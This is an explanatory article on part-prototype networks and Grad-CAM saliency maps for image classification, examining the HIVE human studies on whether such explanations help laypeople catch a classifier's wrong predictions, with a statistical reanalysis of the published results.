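# Part-prototype networks and saliency maps in human studies of model debugging

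## How part prototypes and saliency maps explain an image classification

Part-prototype networks and saliency maps are two ways to show a person why an image classifier chose one class over another. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as bird species or car models. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores using millions of learned numbers. A person can't tell from reading those numbers whether the network distinguished a woodpecker from a sparrow by the bird's head or by the tree trunk behind it.

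A saliency map is a heatmap over a picture that marks the regions that mattered to the network's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that draws such a map for an already trained network. A part-prototype network classifies a picture by comparing regions of it with patches of its training images, and the matching pairs also serve as the explanation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first such network, ProtoPNet. Its explanations take the form described in the title: this part of the new picture looks like that part of a picture whose class is known.

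Part prototypes and saliency maps are both supposed to help people debug classifiers. Whether they do depends partly on the people using them and partly on what the heatmap or the pair of patches represents, so the mechanics come first.

Most of the experiments use CUB-200-2011 (CUB). *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) introduced it with bounding boxes and labelled body parts. Caltech lists 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the official split puts 5,994 in the training set, about 30 per species. Bird species often differ in one small part, such as a wing bar or a stripe near the eye, so the dataset suits a method that compares parts. Few people can name the species, so participants have to rely on the explanation rather than prior knowledge. Caltech warns that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large general collection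 on which researchers usually pretrain their networks. Any overlap could inflate accuracy on CUB, though it should matter less when comparing two networks with the same pretraining.

### From the pixels to a class score in ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet begins with the same convolutional layers as an ordinary black-box network. These layers turn a CUB photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The vector encodes what the picture contains in and around the corresponding region.

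A part prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. Chen and colleagues gave every class ten of them, hence 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. For a new picture the network computes the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and each of the 49 cells (subtract the two vectors number by number, square the differences, add them up). It then converts every distance into a similarity score:

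$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score falls as the distance grows and approaches zero for cells far from the prototype.

Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per cell, which form a coarse map of where in the picture it matches well. The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype, so a head prototype scores high if it closely matches a region anywhere in the picture. For each class, the last layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by learned weights and adds the products. The softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities.

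Suppose a toy network classifies two species, a woodpecker with a head prototype and a wing prototype, and a sparrow with only a head prototype. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.0001, and let the nearest cells in a photograph lie at squared distances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 from the three prototypes, respectively. At the start of training, Chen and colleagues set the last-layer weight to 1 between a prototype and its own class and to −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. These weights give the following sums.

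| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity score | Adds to woodpecker | Adds to sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | −2.30 |
| Woodpecker wing | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| Sparrow head | 1 | 0.69 | −0.35 | 0.69 |
| Class score | | | 6.66 | −2.81 |

Later in training, the negative weights shrink to nearly zero. The woodpecker then scores about 7.0 and the sparrow about 0.7, which softmax converts into a probability of 99.8 per cent for the woodpecker.

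Because the score is logarithmic, a tenfold cut in the squared distance adds roughly 2.3 to it over most of the range, up to a ceiling of 9.2 for this value of $\epsilon$. One close match can thus outweigh many weak ones. Six prototypes at a squared distance of 1, for example, contribute a total of 4.2, less than the single woodpecker head. A class can therefore win because of one prototype, which is harmless if that prototype matches a head but less so if it matches the water the bird was floating on.

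Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Its head matches a prototypical head of the species with a score of 6.499, and its wing matches a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. For every prototype of the class, a reader sees the training patch, a box around the best-matching region of the new photograph, a heatmap, the score, its weight and the product of the two. Anyone could redo the addition by hand, but the scores come with no scale, so a layperson cannot tell whether 4.392 is a good match or a middling one.

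### How the network learns its prototypes

Training runs in three stages, which the developers can repeat. During the opening stage the last-layer weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The quantity to minimise is the usual penalty for misclassifying training images (cross-entropy) plus two weighted terms of the network's own, a clustering loss and a separation loss:

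$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\text{prototypes } p \text{ of class } y_i}\ \min_{\text{cells } z \text{ of image } i}\ \lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\text{prototypes } p \text{ of other classes}}\ \min_{\text{cells } z \text{ of image } i}\ \lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and $y_i$ is the class of image $i$. The clustering loss is low when every training image has a cell close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss has a minus sign, so it is low when every cell of the image is far from all prototypes of other classes. Together, the two losses push each prototype towards something that recurs in its own class and is absent from the others.

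A prototype can respond to something that is not part of the bird. The class label is the only human input to these formulas, and neither loss refers to heads, wings or what a person would call similar. If the photographs of one seabird species all show open sea and those of the other species do not, a prototype that responds to the sea lowers both losses as well as a prototype for the bill would. The sea here is a confounder, a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but does not define the class. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) observe in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that confounders do end up among the prototypes.

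After the opening stage a prototype is still just a point in the feature space, and there is no picture of it to show anyone. The second stage, projection, supplies one. The network searches the cells of all training images of the prototype's class, takes the cell vector nearest to the prototype and overwrites the prototype with it:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z\,\in\,\text{cells of training images of class } k}\ \lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

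From then on, the prototype equals the vector of one cell in one real photograph. To display it, the developers enlarge the prototype's map of scores on that photograph to full size and cut out the smallest rectangle containing the top 5 per cent of values. This rectangle is a display convention, and the cell's vector also depends on pixels outside it, because convolutional layers combine information from a wide neighbourhood.

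Overwriting a prototype could change the classifier's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that when projection moves the prototypes only a little, a correct prediction stays correct if the top two class scores are far enough apart. This guarantee is loose, because with ten prototypes per class the required gap is about 14 points or more, while the woodpecker's two printed matches add up to only about 11. The finished network's accuracy after projection is better evidence that overwriting does little harm.

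In the last stage, the developers freeze everything except the last layer and fit its weights. They penalize every weight that connects a prototype to another class, which pushes these weights from their initial value of −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which the model assigns a bird to one species because it lacks the parts of another.

In the original experiments, adding the prototype layer lowered accuracy on cropped CUB photographs by at most 3.5 percentage points, and raised it slightly on two of the six underlying architectures. Later work has found the original method fragile. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. In the paper's appendix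 (2026), which reports results for networks trained on a fixed computing budget, accuracy on CUB with the DenseNet-161 architecture rose from 69.2 to 78.6 per cent and the number of prototypes fell from 1,983 to 1,062. The 69.2 per cent is well below the 80.1 per cent that Chen and colleagues had reported for the same architecture, but they had trained for much longer.

Newer part-prototype networks keep the basic structure of the original but need not use its logarithmic similarity score. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) defines the family by a maximum over locations followed by a linear last layer, and leaves the choice of similarity function open. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) also keeps the maximum, along with the projection onto training patches. Evidence about the logarithmic score may not apply to these newer networks, but conclusions that follow from showing one best-matching patch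 per prototype should.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM needs no special architecture and no retraining. It is a post hoc explanation, one that people compute for a network whose training took no account of explaining anything. Like ProtoPNet it works on the output of the convolutional layers, but it slices that output the other way. Where ProtoPNet takes the vector in one cell, Grad-CAM takes a feature map: the values of a single channel across all the cells. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the network's score for class $c$ before softmax. The method assigns each feature map a weight,

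$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The fraction on the right is a gradient: it measures how fast the class score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaged over the cells, it gives one number for how strongly the class score depends on the feature map. The heatmap is then the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the function ReLU):

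$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where they hold the values 3 and 1 gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and is highlighted. A cell where they hold 0 and 4 gets −0.8, which ReLU turns into zero, so it stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those cells probably belong to some other class, and without this step their maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. Viewers therefore never see the evidence against the predicted class.

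How faithful a Grad-CAM map is depends on the network. In general, the map's weights are a linear approximation, valid near the input image. But if a network averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages directly into the class scores, the Grad-CAM weights match the network's own up to a constant factor. In that case, a post hoc map can show exactly how much each cell contributed.

A Grad-CAM saliency map shows only which regions of an image support the classification. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that a highlighted patch over a cat does not explain why the network chose "tiger cat". They therefore multiplied the map by a second, finer one that brings out details such as stripes. A prototype network instead tries to explain the choice by showing a known example next to the highlighted region.

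### ProtoTree and BagNet

ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM differ in two ways. ProtoPNet is interpretable by design, meaning that it computes its prediction from the same parts it displays, and it displays them as patches. Grad-CAM explains a network's prediction after the fact, using a heatmap. If people do better with one of the two, either difference could be responsible. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) therefore added two more methods, ProtoTree and BagNet, in *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations on people.

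Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, describe BagNet, a network that is interpretable by design and produces a heatmap. BagNet divides a picture into small overlapping patches, 33 by 33 pixels in one version, and processes each separately, so nothing outside a patch can affect its scores. A linear classifier gives each patch a score for every class, and the network averages these to get the class scores for the whole picture. The heatmap therefore shows the actual scores that determine the classification. Because the position of a patch makes no difference, a picture of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Even so, BagNet put the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures in 2019.

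ProtoTree, introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020), replaces ProtoPNet's final scoring layer with a decision tree that has one prototype at each fork. As in ProtoPNet, the network finds the cell nearest to the prototype. It then sends the picture down the right-hand branch, where the part counts as present, with probability $\exp(-d)$, and otherwise down the left-hand branch. The three squared distances in the toy example would give probabilities of 0.90, 0.73 and 0.37. During training, every picture goes down all branches, with each path weighted by the product of its probabilities, and every leaf holds a distribution over the classes. After training, developers can switch to yes-or-no decisions without losing accuracy.

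A ProtoTree is much smaller than a ProtoPNet. After pruning, a ProtoTree for CUB has about 200 prototypes, and a photograph passes about eight of them before reaching a leaf. The explanation is a series of yes-or-no answers about whether each prototype is present. For example, a bird might be classified as a scarlet tanager because it has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye. Unlike the scoring sheet of a trained ProtoPNet, this explanation regularly uses the absence of parts as evidence. People may find a "no" awkward to check, because they have to judge whether anything in the photograph resembles the prototype patch.

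### Three debugging jobs

"Debugging" covers at least three jobs, and an explanation that is good for one of them can be useless for another.

The most immediate use of an explanation is to help a person judge one prediction. The person sees a picture, the network's answer and an explanation, and must decide whether to accept the answer without knowing the true class. Kim and colleagues set out to imitate this situation. The explanation can help only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones, and there is reason to doubt that this holds for prototypes. ProtoPNet makes a mistake when the prototypes of the wrong class score high, and the person then sees those same high-scoring matches. To catch the error, the person has to look at a pair of patches that the network rates as similar and decide that they are not.

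Finding that a model relies on a confounder is a job for a developer or an auditor, who can look at many pictures and usually knows their classes. The individual predictions may all be correct. Brendel and Bethge describe an example from BagNet, in which the patches that counted most towards "tench", a large freshwater fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people who photograph a tench tend to hold it up as a trophy. No single correct prediction would have looked suspicious, but the pattern is clear across many pictures. In principle, prototypes have a practical advantage for this job. They belong to the model rather than to a picture, so an auditor can go through all 200 or 2,000 of them once. A saliency method produces a new map for every image, and the viewer has to notice what the maps have in common.

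Someone then has to repair the model so that it classifies well when the confounder is missing or appears with the wrong class. The test of a repair is the changed model's accuracy, and the person contributes an instruction. An auditor who has discovered the fingers may have no way to stop the network from using them. Bontempelli and colleagues use part prototypes for this purpose. A person points out a confounded prototype, and further training steers the network away from it.

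### The claim that people can check "this looks like that"

Chen and colleagues claim that ProtoPNet's explanation takes part in its prediction. The architecture confirms this, because the last layer adds up the same scores that the explanation shows. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), who also co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, argues that explaining black boxes after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. She names computer vision among the fields where such models could replace black boxes.

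The other claim is that the network's reasoning resembles the way people explain their own classifications, as when an ornithologist points to a wing bar, so that a person can follow a comparison and see whether it holds. This depends on how people see the two patches, so no architecture can guarantee it, and it can fail even when the explanation accurately shows how the network computed its score. People may not judge similarity the way the network measures it. Brendel and Bethge noted, in a footnote about an early version of ProtoPNet, that two images can be close together in feature space without having anything in common that a person would recognise. *PIP Net* (2023) gives an example of how training could produce such a mismatch. If a class consists of pictures that contain either a sun or a dog, a network that pulls all pictures of a class towards the same prototypes may learn one prototype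 for both. Even when the patches do look alike, a person cannot tell from them whether colour, shape or texture produced the score, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *This looks like what?*

Chen and colleagues supported their claim with examples. They inspected the patches nearest to a few prototypes and found that each prototype's patches showed the same part, such as a head or a wing stripe. They did not ask anyone outside the project to use the explanations. Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier tested Grad-CAM with untrained participants, who could use the maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. Choosing the better of two networks is a different task from spotting one network's wrong answer.

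Few papers analyse existing part-prototype models. Elhadri and colleagues collected 53 papers on these models from leading venues, published from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 45 propose methods, five are surveys and only three analyse existing methods. Kim and colleagues believed theirs was the first human study of ProtoPNet, ProtoTree or BagNet.

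## A direct comparison of prototypes and Grad-CAM for judging whether a prediction is correct

Kim, Meister and colleagues used the same two tasks to test ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, Grad-CAM and BagNet with human participants. The final version of their paper, *HIVE* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2022), reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 people in all. Each study tested one explanation method on one task, sometimes with a variant display. Eleven studies used bird photographs from CUB, and the other eight used ImageNet and tested only Grad-CAM and BagNet.

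The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. All lived in the United States, had completed more than 1,000 jobs and had an approval rate of at least 98 per cent. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The results therefore describe untrained users, and a bird expert or a developer might do better.

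### What the participants saw and did

Each participant first saw a plain-language description of one method, with sample explanations for one correct and one incorrect prediction. The description stayed available throughout.

In the agreement task, a person sees one photograph with the network's prediction and its explanation, then rates on a four-point scale, with no neutral option, how confident they are that the prediction is correct. Kim and colleagues count the upper two points as accepting the prediction. Each person judged ten photographs in random order, five of which the network had misclassified.

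In the distinction task, a person sees one photograph with explanations for four candidate classes and picks the class they believe is correct. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM and BagNet, each person again saw five correctly classified photographs and five misclassified ones. The candidates for a correctly classified photograph were the network's four highest-scoring classes. For a misclassified photograph, they were the three highest-scoring classes plus the true one, so the correct class was always among the options, which is not guaranteed in real use.

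Kim and colleagues replaced the species names with numbers such as "Species 90" because anyone who knows what a cardinal looks like could otherwise have ignored the explanation.

*HIVE* also simplified the displays for the two prototype networks after pilot studies. According to its supplementary material, the ProtoPNet explanation no longer included activation maps, similarity scores, weights or totals. Participants saw patches from the photograph in random order, each next to its prototype and the training image the prototype came from. They rated the similarity of each patch to its prototype from 1 to 4 and then judged the prediction.

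ProtoTree's explanations had to be shortened more, because a path to a leaf can be ten steps long. In the distinction task, participants saw the network's decisions at all but the last two forks. At those two, they decided whether the prototype was present, and their answers led to one of four species.

### Acceptance of right and wrong predictions

The agreement task on CUB gave the following results. Values after ± are standard deviations between participants, and confidence runs from 1 to 4.

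| Method | Right predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Mean confidence, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 ± 24.9 | 53.6 ± 35.9 | 3.0 / 2.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 ± 23.4 | 57.6 ± 28.7 | 3.0 / 2.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 ± 21.5 | 67.2 ± 24.3 | 2.9 / 2.8 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 ± 33.8 | 62.8 ± 34.4 | 2.8 / 2.7 |

With every method, people judged more than half of the wrong predictions to be correct. This share, the false acceptance rate, was lowest with ProtoPNet, at 13.6 percentage points below Grad-CAM's. People accepted correct predictions at practically the same rate with both methods.

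Grad-CAM did poorly partly because its maps for wrong predictions look plausible. Kim and colleagues found that the brightest point of the map fell on the bird for 92 per cent of correct predictions on CUB and 83 per cent of wrong ones. A viewer who accepts a prediction whenever the map highlights the bird will therefore accept most errors. Participants may not have used even this weak cue, since their confidence had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap covered the bird.

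Judging how useful these acceptance rates are requires some arithmetic. The figures in the rest of this subsection were calculated from the published group means and do not appear in *HIVE*.

Anyone can bring the false acceptance rate to zero by rejecting everything, so the two acceptance rates have to go into one measure. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, provides the sensitivity index

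$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of right predictions that people accept and $F$ is the share of wrong ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. For ProtoPNet, $z(0.732)=0.62$ and $z(0.536)=0.09$, which gives a $d'$ of 0.53. The index is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong predictions equally often, however trusting or strict that person is.

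| Method | d′ | Wrong share of rejected predictions, for a classifier that is 80% accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.53 | 30 |
| BagNet | 0.50 | 30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 23 |
| ProtoTree | 0.09 | 21 |

A $d'$ of 0.53 corresponds to a person picking the correct prediction about 65 per cent of the time when shown one correct and one incorrect prediction side by side. A $d'$ of 0.15 corresponds to about 54 per cent. These values probably understate what a typical participant can do, because pooling strict and lenient participants lowers $d'$.

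The last column of the table concerns use in practice. If a classifier is 80 per cent accurate, 80 of every 100 predictions are right and 20 are wrong. At the measured rates, people using ProtoPNet would reject about 21 of the right predictions and 9 of the wrong ones. About 30 per cent of the rejected predictions would therefore be wrong, compared with 20 per cent if people rejected predictions at random. People using Grad-CAM would reject about 22 right predictions and 7 wrong ones, so about 23 per cent of the rejected predictions would be wrong. With either method, a developer who reviewed only the rejected predictions would spend most of the time on correct ones, and with ProtoPNet would still miss about 11 of the 20 errors.

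A person who accepted every prediction would judge 80 of the 100 correctly, compared with about 68 for the ProtoPNet users. The users' judgement may still be useful, because missing an error may do far more harm than an unnecessary check. But people would probably reject fewer predictions if they expected fewer errors than in the experiment, where half of the predictions were wrong.

Welch's t test, which requires only the means, standard deviations and group sizes, can show whether the gap between ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM is likely to be more than noise. For the false acceptance rate, the p-value is 0.03 and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is 1.4 to 25.8 percentage points. The p-value for the acceptance of correct predictions is 0.86.

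The p-value of 0.03 is somewhat too low. Kim and colleagues used ten sets of photographs per study and gave each set to five people, so the 50 participants were not independent. If a tenth of the variance between participants came from the set they saw, the p-value would rise to about 0.06. The four methods also form six possible pairs, and after correcting for six comparisons the difference would not be statistically significant, even without the adjustment for shared sets. A real ProtoPNet advantage is plausible on this evidence, but it could be anywhere from trivial to large.

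### The reverse order in the distinction task

On correctly classified photographs, Grad-CAM did best. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, Kim and colleagues also asked participants to choose the class they thought the network had predicted. The table gives the percentage who chose the class in question.

| Method | True class, network right | True class, network wrong | Predicted class, network right | Predicted class, network wrong |
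|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2 ± 33.3 | 26.4 ± 19.8 | 69.2 ± 32.3 | 53.6 ± 27.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5 ± 30.3 | not run | not run | not run |
| BagNet | 45.6 ± 28.0 | 32.0 ± 20.8 | 50.4 ± 32.8 | 30.0 ± 24.1 |
| ProtoTree | 33.8 ± 15.9 | not run | not run | not run |

Grad-CAM leads ProtoPNet by 16.7 points. The same t test gives a p-value of 0.01 and an interval from 4.1 to 29.3 points, and the same allowance for shared photographs raises the p-value to about 0.03. So the statistical evidence for Grad-CAM in this task is, if anything, slightly stronger than the evidence for ProtoPNet in the agreement task.

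The two results are compatible because participants can succeed on a correctly classified photograph without checking the prediction. The network's prediction is then the true class, so anyone who identifies the prediction also gets the right answer. Grad-CAM users could often identify the prediction but could not tell when it was wrong. On misclassified photographs, they identified it 53.6 per cent of the time but chose the true class 26.4 per cent of the time, which is about what guessing would give.

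The scaling of the heatmaps probably helped Grad-CAM users in the distinction task, where Kim and colleagues put the four maps for a photograph on a common brightness scale. Their network, a ResNet-50, averages its last feature maps, so Grad-CAM's weights match the network's own and a brighter map tends to mean a higher class score. For the agreement task, they scaled each map separately from 0 to 1, so a weakly supported prediction looked as bright as a strongly supported one. ProtoPNet users had no equivalent of brightness in either task, because their display left out the similarity scores.

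An earlier version of the experiment suggests how much the scaling of heatmaps can matter. In the first version of *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues scaled each ImageNet heatmap against the maps for all 1,000 classes, and participants picked the true class 27.8 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 42.0 per cent with BagNet. In the published version, which scales the four displayed maps against one another, the figures are 40.6 per cent for Grad-CAM and 32.2 per cent for BagNet, averaged over right and wrong predictions. The order reversed although the methods hadn't changed. Other details may have differed between the versions, but the ranking seems to depend as much on the display as on the explanation.

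The table has no result for ProtoPNet on misclassified photographs, which is the important one for catching errors. Kim and colleagues left those photographs out because the task was already long. Participants had to go through the prototypes of four species for every picture, so the researchers cut the number of pictures from ten to four and kept only correctly classified ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ProtoPNet users would do better than chance on the network's errors or follow the network as Grad-CAM users did.

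With only the patches to look at, people picked the class ProtoPNet had correctly predicted 54.5 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM users, who saw four heatmaps on a common scale, did so more often, but this does not show that ProtoPNet's explanations are worse.

### Example photographs and Grad-CAM's deficit

The ProtoPNet display showed each prototype patch with its source image, a photograph of the predicted species. Participants could ignore the patches and compare the whole test bird with the birds in those photographs. Grad-CAM users in the main comparison saw only the test photograph with a heatmap on it, and had no other photograph of the predicted species to compare it with.

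Kim and colleagues noticed the imbalance and ran another version of the agreement task, in which Grad-CAM and BagNet users also saw three example photographs of the predicted class. On CUB, Grad-CAM users now accepted 83.2 per cent of correct predictions, up from 72.4 per cent, and 63.2 per cent of wrong ones, down from 67.2 per cent. BagNet users in this version accepted 83.6 per cent of correct predictions and 55.6 per cent of wrong ones.

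Kim and colleagues stress that people still believed most of the wrong predictions, but the comparison with ProtoPNet is just as important. Adding three example photographs raises Grad-CAM's $d'$, calculated as before, from 0.15 to 0.62, slightly above ProtoPNet's 0.53. It raises BagNet's from 0.50 to 0.84. ProtoPNet users judged 59.8 per cent of the predictions correctly. With the photographs, Grad-CAM users judged 60.0 per cent correctly and BagNet users 64.0 per cent.

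ProtoPNet still has a lower false acceptance rate than Grad-CAM with examples, but the remaining 9.6-point difference has a p-value of 0.11. People using ProtoPNet also rejected more correct predictions, so they seem to have been stricter overall rather than better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

The best reason to doubt that the prototypes themselves produced ProtoPNet's advantage is that seeing what the predicted species looks like may account for all of it. Kim and colleagues did not test the three photographs without the heatmap, which would have shown how much the heatmap contributes, or the ProtoPNet display without the source images, which would have shown how much the patches contribute.

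### Other differences between the groups

Besides the explanation, the network also differed between methods, and the studies took different amounts of time.

| Method | Network | Accuracy on CUB (%) | Mean duration (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.9 | 13.6 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 81.7 | 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 81.0 | 6.9 |
| BagNet | BagNet-33 | 74.2 | 6.6 |

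Networks can differ in how obvious their mistakes are. One may confuse two kinds of tern that most people couldn't tell apart, while another may mistake a duck for a gull. With ten sets of photographs and five errors in each, a method's false acceptance rate on CUB is based on at most 50 wrong predictions. If ProtoPNet's 50 were more obvious than those of the network used with Grad-CAM, people would have caught more of them with any explanation, even a useless one. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it only means that the networks make errors equally often.

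The ImageNet results partly test whether such rankings hold on other datasets. The false acceptance rate was 55.2 per cent with Grad-CAM and 64.4 per cent with BagNet, the reverse of their order on CUB. The corresponding $d'$ values were 0.42 and 0.04. Either the better heatmap depends on the dataset, or differences of this size vary from sample to sample. Both possibilities give little reason to rank Grad-CAM against ProtoPNet in general, since the two were compared only on CUB.

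The time difference in the agreement task is larger than the table shows, because the published ProtoPNet mean combines two studies. In the first version of the paper, the ProtoPNet agreement study took 16.4 minutes on average and the distinction study 10.9. People in the agreement study therefore spent more than twice as long on ten photographs as the average Grad-CAM user.

Much of that time must have gone into rating patches. After pruning, the ProtoPNet model had 1,669 prototypes, or about eight per species. If the display showed all of them, each person rated about 80 pairs in the agreement task and about 130 in the distinction task. Kim and colleagues wanted the ratings partly to make sure that people looked at every component of the explanation, but Grad-CAM users had no such task. Rating each part before judging the whole might make people more critical, and users outside the laboratory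 who only glance at the patches would lose that benefit. The ratings might also tire people, which would put ProtoPNet at a disadvantage. Giving a Grad-CAM group a similar task, such as rating how much of the bird the map covers, would have helped to separate the effect of rating from the effect of the explanation type.

The study also had no group that judged predictions without any explanation. Kim and colleagues argue in a footnote that, because they hid the species names, a bare prediction like "Species 90" would have given people nothing to judge by, so they compared their results with chance instead. The argument works, at least roughly, for the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, though a blurred or half-hidden bird might still make people suspicious.

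Chance performance cannot serve as a baseline for trust, because it is compatible with any acceptance rate. Kim and colleagues interpret the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they get an explanation for it. But people who assume that classifiers are usually right might accept 70 per cent of predictions shown without an explanation. In that case, the 67.2 per cent acceptance rate with Grad-CAM would mean that the heatmap created no extra trust. If people would accept only half of the predictions without an explanation, the heatmap did mislead them. The experiment shows that people given explanations accept most wrong predictions, but it does not show whether the explanations cause this.

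### ProtoTree and the question of whether people understood it

People could barely use ProtoTree to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Trouble understanding decision trees probably doesn't explain this, because participants answered 86.5 per cent of the questions correctly in a warm-up where a small tree sorted fruit by colour, number and shape. Kim and colleagues also ran a second version of the agreement task, in which people marked the first step they disagreed with instead of rating the similarity of every pair. Accuracy in this version was 52.8 per cent, no better than chance.

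The warm-up rules out one explanation, but the difficulty of the individual decisions remains a possible one. It is easy to tell whether a banana is yellow, but harder to decide whether a patch of grey plumage counts as "absent" from a photograph of a greyish bird, and ProtoTree requires several such decisions in a row. The distinction task gives an idea of how hard this is. Participants had to make the same choice as the network at both of the last two forks to reach the right species, and 33.8 per cent did. If the forks were equally hard and independent, participants agreed with the network on 58 per cent of the individual decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random.

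The published accuracy figures for ProtoTree's agreement task are slightly inconsistent. Kim and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 53.6 per cent in the text, but their results table gives 66.0 per cent on correct predictions and 37.2 per cent on incorrect ones. Every participant judged five of each, so the overall figure should be the mean, 51.6 per cent, a difference of ten of the 500 answers. The supplementary material has no combined figure that would settle which number is correct, and one passage in the first version of the paper gives a third value, 54.5 per cent. With the published standard deviation, 53.6 per cent differs from chance with a p-value of 0.10 and 51.6 per cent with a p-value of 0.46, so neither shows that people did better than guessing.

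### What people thought of the explanations

Participants rated their own understanding of the method on a scale from 1 to 5 after reading the description, after finishing the task and after learning how well they had done. The averages across all 19 studies were 3.7, 3.8 and 3.5, so ratings fell only after participants learned their results. One participant, surprised to have done hardly better than guessing, wrote, "I thought I had a good idea of the model."

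These ratings are a poor guide to how useful an explanation is. Both groups rated their understanding favorably after the agreement task on CUB, before seeing their results, with Grad-CAM users at 3.8 and ProtoPNet users at 4.0. Yet the plain Grad-CAM display had barely helped its users spot errors, and a developer who relied on the ratings would have missed this.

Kim and colleagues then asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the model with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds for teaching, 8.2 points for a grocery checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car. Participants who had completed the agreement task with ProtoPNet wanted 5.8, 7.8 and 9.4 points, respectively.

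People probably do demand more extra accuracy from a model without explanations as the stakes rise. Several participants wrote that they wanted either an explanation or a clearly better model when mistakes are dangerous. The absolute numbers are less reliable. In the first version's ProtoPNet study, the model's accuracy was 79.9 per cent and the answer scale ran from 70 to 100 per cent, so random answers would average 5.1 points above the model's accuracy, close to what people demanded for low-risk uses. The people who would give up accuracy for an explanation in a self-driving car wanted to use it to check the model, but participants in the agreement task missed most of the model's errors even with explanations.

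### The objections of Davoodi and colleagues

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE's design is flawed for assessing prototype networks. They criticize both the display and the questions participants had to answer.

They consider fine-grained ratings unreliable because people differ in what they mean by "somewhat similar" or "somewhat confident". This is a fair concern about average ratings, but it applies less to the acceptance rates, which depend only on whether a person chose the "correct" or the "incorrect" side of the scale. Kim and colleagues had left out a neutral option on the similarity scale for much the same reason, to make people form an opinion.

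A deeper disagreement concerns the use of class labels. Davoodi and colleagues point out that HIVE measures the quality of prototypes by whether people get the species right, though nothing suggests that the participants knew the fine differences between 200 kinds of bird. Kim and colleagues chose birds because participants would lack this knowledge. A prototype may clearly show a red head and still fail to separate two species that both have one. The agreement task is therefore an unfair test of whether prototypes are clear, but an appropriate test of whether they help a layperson catch a wrong prediction, since a clear patch that fits both the right and the wrong species doesn't help with that.

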